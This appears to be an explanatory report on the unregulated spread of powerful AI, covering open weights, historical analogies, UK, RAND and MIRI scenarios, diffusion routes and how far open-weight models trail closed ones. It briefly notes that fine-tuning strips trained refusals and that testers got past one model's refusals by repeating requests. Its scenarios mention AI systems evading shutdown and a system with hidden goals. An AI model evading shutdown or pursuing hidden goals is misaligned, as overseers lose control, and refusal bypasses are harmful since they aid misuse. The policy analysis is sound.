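# Unregulated proliferation of powerful AI: who would gain access, and what would follow

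## What unregulated proliferation of AI means

Unregulated proliferation of AI means that very capable AI systems are available to almost anyone and no authority can enforce rules on who has them or how people use them. The term "proliferation" comes from arms control, where it means the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to new countries or groups. AI researchers use it in much the same sense. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, describes non-proliferation measures as those aimed at "preventing dangerous resources or knowledge from reaching bad actors".

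Researchers disagree about how bad unregulated proliferation would be. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warned that when many parties have a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, and they recommended restricting access to the most dangerous models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if anyone could download them, but that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. Both concerns are easier to assess when three variables are considered separately.

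One is capability, meaning what a system enables its user to do. This has to be measured in absolute terms, because a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date) stops being one within months but gets no worse at planning an attack on a hospital's computer network. Whether it stays dangerous depends on how much the hospital has improved its defences in the meantime.

Another is the number of parties that hold the system, which loosely means that they can use it, whether on their own copy or through someone else's service. The last is whether enforceable rules govern its use. Rules on paper are common, but a prohibition leaves a model ungoverned if nobody can monitor or punish violations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's downloadable models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

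Unregulated proliferation means that AI systems are highly capable, many people or organizations have them, and no enforceable rules govern them. All three conditions are matters of degree, and there are no agreed thresholds for them. As of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding which advanced models are safe to release.

### Weights, compute and safeguards

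When a company trains a model, it produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model turns requests into useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the file and the hardware to run it can use the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

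Compute is the hardware, and the time on it, needed to train or run a model. Training takes far more compute than running does, so the original developer bears most of the expense, but anyone who later obtains the model still needs hardware to run it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some downloadable models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at roughly $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

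A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights, so users can reach it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, ranging from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights are published along with the training code and data. The levels in between include, from less to more open, models inside an app, models that other software can query, models that customers can adjust on the developer's own machines, and models with downloadable weights. The step to downloadable weights matters most for control, because users no longer have to send their requests through the developer.

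A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the safeguards against misuse that depend on controlling access: monitoring, filters that block dangerous requests, account bans and the option of withdrawing the model. The model's trained refusals remain, but anyone with the weights can often remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Sometimes even fine-tuning is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

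### Four combinations of access and rules

Suppose that capability is high. Access can then be wide or narrow, and use can be governed or ungoverned.

A hosted chatbot with a billion users is widely available but still governed, because the company has the only copy, can see what people ask of it, and can refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such withdrawal in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. No company could have done the same with a model already stored on thousands of private machines.

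Access can also be controlled and limited to certain users, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls "structured access". For example, a developer might let vetted security teams use a model that is good at finding software flaws, under contract and with logs that a regulator can inspect.

Access to AI is narrow but ungoverned when one government or company has the best systems to itself and answers to nobody. The number of holders alone is a poor measure of the danger, because a secret police with the only superhuman surveillance system would threaten the people living under it.

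The remaining case, in which access is wide and ungoverned, is the subject of this report. The nearest current examples are the capable open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Access to these models is wide and control over their use is weak. Whether they fully fit this case depends on whether they are capable enough, since they trail the best closed models by some months. Governments also haven't settled what they want. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that in a July 2026 speech Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for security and controllability.

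Proliferation, in the sense used here, is different from widespread use. If a million more office workers sign up for a monitored service, that increases adoption without increasing proliferation. Proliferation is also different from the spread of open-source software. Such software normally comes with the human-readable code needed to rebuild it, whereas most "open" models come without their training data or full training code, so outsiders can run and change them but cannot reproduce them from scratch. Most open-source programs, such as spreadsheets and web browsers, also don't give anyone a dangerous ability.

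Unregulated proliferation does not require lawlessness either. Fraud and murder remain crimes whatever tool the criminal used. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary from AI Frontiers, argues that existing policies and institutions already cover almost every area where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. This is a fair response to claims of a legal vacuum, but criminal law mostly works after the act, on people whom the police can find. Unregulated proliferation removes the earlier chance to deny someone the tool or notice the preparations. Societies manage without that chance for kitchen knives because one person with a knife can do only limited harm before somebody intervenes.

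### Hard cases

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a leading closed model and sell them to a single criminal gang. This is ungoverned proliferation, even though the dangerous capability has reached only one new holder. It could become widespread overnight, because the gang can resell or publish the file and still keep its own copy. The theft is also worse than an ordinary open release in one respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the thieves would have a top model, potentially without any of the mitigations that a developer builds into a planned release. According to the same report, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

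A small open-weight model that can do little more than summarise emails is not capable enough to count as powerful AI, however many people download it. Such models are common. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a gap that large is reason enough not to assume that every open-weight model is dangerous. For models too weak to do serious harm, the benefits of release may well outweigh the added risk.

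A paid service that checks nobody is harder to classify. Suppose a company keeps its weights private but takes anonymous payment, keeps no logs and refuses no requests. Its model is closed, but in practice use is wide and ungoverned, so it meets the definition above. Unlike an open release, this situation is reversible, because a court or regulator with power over the company can order it to start checking customers, or shut it down. Keeping weights closed therefore makes it possible to govern use, but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

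### Nuclear material, cryptography and drones

People debating AI proliferation often compare AI with earlier technologies that spread against governments' wishes. Three properties matter most: whether a holder can copy the technology for free, whether anyone can recall it, and whether outsiders can detect it.

| Technology | Free to copy? | Possible to recall? | Possible to detect? |
|---|---|---|---|
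| Nuclear material | No | In principle, as a finite stock that inspectors can count | Yes, from tiny traces |
| Published cryptography | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Drones | No, each one needs parts | Only piece by piece | With difficulty when small |
| Released model weights | Yes, though running them takes compute | No | Rarely on a private machine, more easily in a large data centre |

Cryptography is the closest match to AI in how easily it can be copied. In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and US authorities opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act. According to Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, the government dropped the case in early 1996 and the export restrictions collapsed in 2000. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020), who worked at the company behind PGP, describes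 a 1997 plan to print the complete source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners read easily, because the company's lawyers believed that no export rule could forbid the sale of books. A similar argument may be made about AI, as Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether US law would treat weights as speech.

Export controls on encryption software, which is easy to copy, failed within a decade. That failure did little harm, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and banks and shops now depend on it. A similar failure with AI might do more harm, because a capable model will work on whatever task its holder sets, including attacks.

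Drones are an example of wide, weakly governed access to a weapon. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks over the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Commercial drones cost less than $1,000, according to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*, and their civilian uses make export limits hard to design, as DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky* explains. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes their rapid spread in Myanmar to commercial parts and freely shared know-how. Still, someone has to buy or build each drone, so a group's budget and workshop limit how many it can fly. AI model weights can be copied without any manufacturing, and the closest equivalent limit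 is the compute needed to run many copies at once.

The nuclear comparison has the most influence on policy, and it holds up reasonably well for how AI is made. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares using chips to train a model with enriching uranium for fuel or bombs, since both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Chips may even be easier to control, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, while each of the goods with civil and military uses on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers is more skeptical, citing large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China and the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up.

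The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model's weights are released. Knowing how to design a nuclear bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the designer still needs uranium. Weights, however, are the product of the expensive step, training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that their release has no obvious nuclear parallel, since a person with moderate expertise could skip that step. The comparison also fails on detection, because routine inspections pick up the measurable signatures of nuclear materials, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) stresses, while chips are not radioactive and a file on a disk gives off nothing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that there is no usable line between civil and military versions of AI. A model that repairs a company's code can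 also look for security holes in someone else's.

The nuclear comparison is still useful despite these failures. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it and concluded that much of its value lies in showing which nuclear policies would not carry over to AI. One doubtful lesson is that controlling materials is what limited the spread of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* credits a robust regime with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues instead that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. If that is right, proliferation was limited largely by the choices of fewer than two hundred governments about a weapon with no everyday use. A downloadable AI model could have millions of holders, nearly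 all of them with ordinary reasons to want it.

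## How governments and researchers have pictured such a world

Very capable AI has not yet proliferated without regulation, so descriptions of such a world have to come from scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which does foresight work for other departments, has written two sets, both extending to 2030. Officials use them to test how well a policy would work in different futures.

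The first set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, is now mainly of historical interest. GO-Science wrote it quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. The team consulted more than 70 experts, chose five factors that seemed both important and hard to predict, and scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor.

Two of the five scenarios have the top score for access. In "AI Wild West", many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems. Tools made for malicious use multiply, and the authorities struggle with the number of systems. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable open-source models that behave unpredictably, and both misuse and accidents cause serious harm. This second scenario most closely matches unregulated proliferation as defined above, scoring 5 for capability, 5 for access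 and 1 for safety.

Both of these wide-access scenarios scored 1 or 2 for safety, while the three narrow-access scenarios all scored 4 or 5. This split is partly a result of how the scenarios were selected. Five factors with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The team discarded the ones it found incoherent, and experts voted on the remaining 13. GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely benign future, so a scenario with wide access and good safety was unlikely to appear.

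### Open Frontier

GO-Science published the second set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It replaced AI Wild West with "Open Frontier" and merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into "Take-Off", where a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. As a result, no scenario in the current set combines very wide access with high capability.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
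|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Wild West (2023) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open Frontier (2026) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow Burn (2026) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth (2026) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (2026) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030. A 5 for access ("distribution and model access") means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and open-weight models are about as good as closed ones. A 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. In Open Frontier, these systems write nearly all code and outperform human experts at cybersecurity, but they need occasional human help and remain weak at open-ended work.

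Businesses in this world mostly use open-weight models because they are cheaper and need less compute. This shift lowers the valuations of the leading AI companies in 2028 and triggers a wider market correction. By 2030, American, European and Chinese suppliers compete, and Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe.

States and criminal groups also use AI to automate hacking campaigns that run for weeks, and defences generally fail to keep up. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, some of which then evade shutdown. GO-Science adds that malicious actors could exploit the models' scientific abilities to cause serious harm, but doesn't describe such an attack.

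Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of them find other jobs, often at much lower pay, and employment in health and education changes little. Labour displacement scores 3. Meanwhile, the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence. China uses other countries' dependence on its systems to gain power, and Western regulation has little effect on those systems. Hostile states disrupt critical infrastructure with frequent cyberattacks.

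The scenario also has benefits. Productivity rises considerably, adoption is about as fast as the internet's was in the early 2000s, and middle-sized countries depend less on the US. Outsiders can also examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones.

### How much of the difference is due to access?

Open Frontier and "Slow Burn" have the same capability score and nearly the same description of what AI can do. It is tempting to treat them as an experiment in which access rises from 3 to 5 and security falls from 4 to 2. (Even the size of the rise is uncertain, since an annex gives Slow Burn an access score of 2.)

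But the two scenarios also differ in several other ways. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, while in Slow Burn it slows because of limits in compute, data and model design. Cooperation is also a point lower in Open Frontier. A conflict gives states reasons to attack each other's networks whether or not anyone can download a good model.

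Adoption differs even more, at 3 in Open Frontier and 1 in Slow Burn. Companies in Open Frontier often give AI systems significant access and autonomy. In Slow Burn, legal, social and safety concerns hold them back. A hijacked system does more damage if it can already move money or change records. Part of this gap is an effect of access, because cheap open models encourage firms to adopt AI, so it would be wrong to subtract the whole gap when estimating what access changes.

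The hardest difference to explain is that defenders roughly keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn, where AI helps them find and fix security holes, but fall behind in Open Frontier, where their tools are equally capable. GO-Science points to the weaker safeguards of open models, which would explain more attacks, but not why defenders with the same models do worse.

GO-Science built the scenarios from an evidence annex that already listed lower security as likely to accompany wider access. The two scenarios help trace how wide access might cause harm, but they can't measure how much harm it causes.

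### Augmented Growth and shared standards

In "Augmented Growth", AI progress continues and systems are much more capable than in "Open Frontier", yet security scores 5. After dangerous incidents frighten governments into action, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, and defensive AI stops most large-scale threats. Humans stay involved in most work, displacement scores only 2, and the economy booms.

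The access score is 3, the same as in Slow Burn, and open-weight models have partly closed the gap with closed ones. Access is therefore fairly wide. Some rules exist, but they are weaker than you would expect from the scores, because countries comply only partially and nobody can reliably confirm who is cheating. GO-Science warns that dangerous systems could still proliferate during the 2030s.

Two other scenarios complicate the lesson. "Transformation Economy" scores lowest for cooperation but still gets 4 for security, and two American companies dominate its market. In "Take-Off", access is narrow, but security is the worst of all because the leading AI system has developed hidden goals. Unlike the 2023 set, the newer one includes a disaster that has little to do with wide access.

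### Light-Touch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks building superhuman AI soon would, by default, lead to humans losing control. Their paper describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", the one most like the present, the US government mostly leaves AI companies alone, though it may help them protect their model weights from theft. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the default path, someone will openly release highly capable models, even though nobody has decided that everyone should have powerful AI.

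The two researchers rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as high in this world, and the risks of war and permanent bad government as medium. In their "US National Project" scenario, where Washington takes charge and tries to dominate AI, they rate the risk of misuse as low but the risks of war and permanent bad government as high. These ratings are their own judgements.

Barnett and Scher's main argument is against "defensive acceleration", whose supporters hope to make wide access safe by developing protective technology faster than weapons. They argue that once terrorists have advanced AI, deterrence won't stop all of them, since a suicide attacker doesn't fear retaliation. Society would then have to block every kind of attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to build than to defend against. They concede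 that strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies might help, but those would require far more government involvement than Light-Touch allows.

"Every kind of attack" is a demanding standard. Societies survive many attacks they fail to prevent, so the argument works only for weapons that could kill on an enormous scale. For those weapons the argument is serious, and it depends on how much AI helps someone make them.

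Barnett and Scher also think Light-Touch wouldn't last, because governments would step in once AI began to affect military power and national security. They prefer an international ability to halt dangerous AI development, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the conclusion that every other path carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

### RAND's decentralised futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines who would gain power in eight possible futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The team tested and revised the futures in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. Four of the eight involve several developers rather than one.

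Having several developers is different from everyone having access. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the US, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the US and its allies restrict their rivals' access to chips and data. Attack and defence stay roughly balanced, and widespread use of AGI makes society more resilient because people can afford better protection. In "Cold War 2", AGI is so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, and the US and China end up as nervous equals. "The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident that leads to a treaty with international monitoring of data centres, but the US and China both secretly evade it.

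Only "The Wild Frontier" describes unregulated proliferation. In it, AGI is cheap and easy to develop. Export controls fail, new producers learn to make advanced chips, and models spread through open release or theft. States, companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own purposes, and the less cautious among them train superintelligent systems. Some systems malfunction and damage infrastructure. Governments exhaust their resources responding to many threats at once and lose power to other groups.

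The Wild Frontier differs from Cold War 2 mainly in the cost of building AGI, which is useful to know because observers can track that cost as it changes. But a high training cost limits access only while the finished weights stay secret. Pavel and colleagues recognise this by including open release and theft among the routes to The Wild Frontier.

The unregulated spread of powerful AI has been compared to the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test led Americans to fear that many other countries would soon have the bomb. Most of those countries never built one, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds.

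### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All three groups expect wide, uncontrolled access to increase malicious use, and they expect one country's rules to have little force over models made in other countries. They also agree that such a world would have economic benefits. Barnett and Scher, for example, list fast economic benefit as an advantage of their Light-Touch scenario.

These accounts differ on what happens to governments. States remain the main powers in Open Frontier, where China gains from supplying everyone else, but they lose out in The Wild Frontier. Barnett and Scher expect governments to intervene before that happens, which would make unregulated proliferation a temporary phase. GO-Science, by contrast, describes steady economic growth in Open Frontier through the 2030s.

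The accounts also disagree about defence. Pavel and colleagues can imagine defenders keeping pace as AGI spreads among several countries, while Barnett and Scher call it reckless to rely on that. The accounts assume very different speeds of progress, too. GO-Science connects wide access with a slowdown that lets open models catch up, whereas Barnett and Scher expect open release while AI is advancing towards superintelligence.

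### What scenarios can show

None of these accounts is a forecast. GO-Science declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are, and Pavel and colleagues chose theirs for impact rather than probability. Agreement among the accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers share sources. For example, the RAND and MIRI papers both cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* and the forecast *AI 2027*.

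Scenarios are useful for finding gaps in a plan. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, urges governments to prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI within five years. GO-Science left UK government policy out of its scenarios so that officials could add a policy and see what changed. Leaving policy out makes the harms look less manageable than they might be. In its earlier set of scenarios, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

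The slowdown in Open Frontier deserves the most suspicion. GO-Science places it after 2028, so events up to December 2026 cannot rule it out, but there is no sign of it yet. According to figures from the evaluator METR, cited by GO-Science, the length of software task that leading models could finish about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science also reports early signs that models could go on to complete tasks lasting weeks.

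In the Open Frontier scenario, AI systems are also poor at original insight in 2030. In June 2026, GO-Science judged that general-purpose systems still struggled with this but saw emerging signs of progress. Progress has also been uneven, and METR's figures track software tasks with checkable results, so they don't directly measure broader and messier work.

If the slowdown never comes, closed models may pull further ahead and the score for access would fall, but the world wouldn't necessarily be safer. In the Transformation Economy scenario, where progress continues, open-weight models trail the best models by about 18 months and access scores only 1. GO-Science still expects those open-weight models to give attackers significant help, because when progress is fast, a model 18 months behind the best can still be very capable.

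## How powerful AI spreads, and how far free models trail the best

How soon a dangerous capability becomes widely available depends on how it spreads. The first developer can publish its model's weights, or someone can steal or leak them. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, or build a comparable model independently once training is cheap enough. A company can also rent out a model without checking who its customers are.

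### Publication, theft and leaks

Publication is the best documented of these routes. The Chinese start-up Moonshot began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It kept the promise, and anyone can now download the model for free.

Running such a model is harder than downloading it. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. That is about 70 times more than a top gaming computer can handle, so users need data-centre hardware, which they can rent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 this way, downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on cloud servers with advanced AI chips,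 according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 one day after the US restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. Z.ai could not switch off GLM-5.2 even if a court ordered it to. A developer's last chance to act is before publication. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

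Theft and leaks can spread a model that its developer never meant to publish. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. They would pay for a break-in instead of a training run, but would still need the same hardware as any other user to run the model. An employee with access to the weights could leak them without a break-in. A stolen model may stay contained for a while, because thieves have reasons to keep a valuable model to themselves and the police might seize their copies. That containment ends if someone posts the weights online.

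Training methods leak too. Pilz and colleagues observe that the leading developers now publish few details of how they train models, so competitors mostly learn of improvements when staff change jobs. They still have to pay for training, but less than before.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer of a weaker model sends many questions to a stronger one, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so the company that built it can lose part of its lead even if it keeps the model closed and has no security breach.

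The answers are cheap by the standards of AI development. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million tokens of output, by Willison's figures (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $10,000. The developer also needs a fairly good model to start from and the compute and expertise to train it, so distillation suits AI companies and research groups better than individuals.

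Further training can greatly improve an existing model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2, including more than doubled scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, to extra training on the same base. Those gains may not have come from distillation, and outsiders rarely see a company's training data, so it is hard to tell how much distillation has improved open-weight models.

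A developer that notices someone harvesting its model's answers can ban the accounts responsible, but it cannot take back the answers or remove what another model has learned from them. Its surest protection is to keep its best model private, because distilling a model requires access to its answers.

### Falling training costs

A developer without access to another developer's model weights or answers can wait until training becomes affordable. In a simple model by Pilz and colleagues, a developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many calculations *b* this money buys, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The efficiency of the training method determines the performance *p* that those calculations produce, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods.

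This improvement has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more parties can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone. Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading company, a smaller company and an individual who all want the same ability. The leading company gets it first, then the smaller company, and the individual gets it last. By then, the leading company has moved well beyond it.

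How long the individual has to wait depends on how fast costs fall. If they fall threefold each year, the performance of a model that cost $100 million to train can be matched three years later for about $3.7 million ($100 million ÷ 3³). That starting cost is the upper end of what OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4 in 2023. An older case gives some support for this rate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

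More recent evidence suggests a faster fall. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, matching the $100 million model would cost about $463,000 after three years. Chips have also roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite, and if that continued the cost would be closer to $160,000. The assumed rate matters more over longer periods. After five years, even without better chips, the cost would be about $410,000 if compute needs fell threefold a year and about $13,000 if they fell sixfold.

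These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost a newcomer far more than the final training run. They are also accurate only if past trends continue. Still, within a few years many universities and medium-sized firms should be able to afford a level of performance that only a few companies could afford in 2023. No authority can reverse a general fall in costs, though limits on chip sales could slow it.

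Falling costs also help the leading companies. If the cost of training a given model falls sixfold each year, a company that still spends $100 million after three years gets a model that would have cost $21.6 billion at the start. Leading companies have also been raising their budgets. OpenAI's reported spending grew about twentyfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

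A lead in AI matters less on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even the richest company can't do much better than a student. Some harmful tasks may be like this. If a cheap model can break into a poorly protected network, an intruder gains little from a better one, although the network's owner might use a better one to find the weaknesses first.

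### Hosted services and running costs

Many people who want to use a large open-weight model lack the hardware to run it. They can pay a hosting company instead, and because the weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can become a host. If a host doesn't check its customers, anyone with an internet connection and a way to pay can use the model. It is unclear how many hosts skip these checks. A court can shut down a careless host, but another can offer the same model the next day, so shutting down one host achieves less than it would if the weights were secret.

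The best open-weight models are not always cheap to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output on Moonshot's service, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. AISI found bigger cost differences on hacking tasks when it compared models of similar ability. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

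A full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper, but the model didn't get as far as one that Anthropic had released seven months earlier. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, so people who run the models on their own machines may pay more or less.

Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering drops by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If hacking followed the same trend, GLM-5.2's $46 attempt would cost between $5 and $9 a year later, and a criminal who could afford ten attempts one year could afford 50 to 100 the next.

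### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding the closed model that first reached an open-weight model's level and counting the months since. The most recent estimate, about three months, comes from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most other estimates fall between four and seven months.

| Who measured | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
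|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

AISI compared individual open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few simulated networks and many short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had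 narrowed. However, the models in this comparison came too early to show whether open-weight developers could match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This method favors open-weight models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required a strictly higher score. Epoch had earlier used the more generous method to find an average lag of three months for January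 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch scores hacking ability separately. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Raschka used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

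### Why the estimates differ

AISI and Epoch disagree partly because AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch's hacking estimate counts up to October. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, as it had planned, the model's lag at release was roughly four to six months, which is within AISI's range. Epoch's higher figure is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models had started to fall further behind in hacking.

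The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February on hacking and one from December 2025 overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Kimi K3.1 Pro does even better on a different Artificial Analysis index, where only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher in October 2026, according to Willison.

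Developers can also prepare their models for well-known public tests, which makes the lag look shorter. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and CAISI's results fit this. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test may simply be harder in ways that favour the better model, but the public test alone would still have made the two look close.

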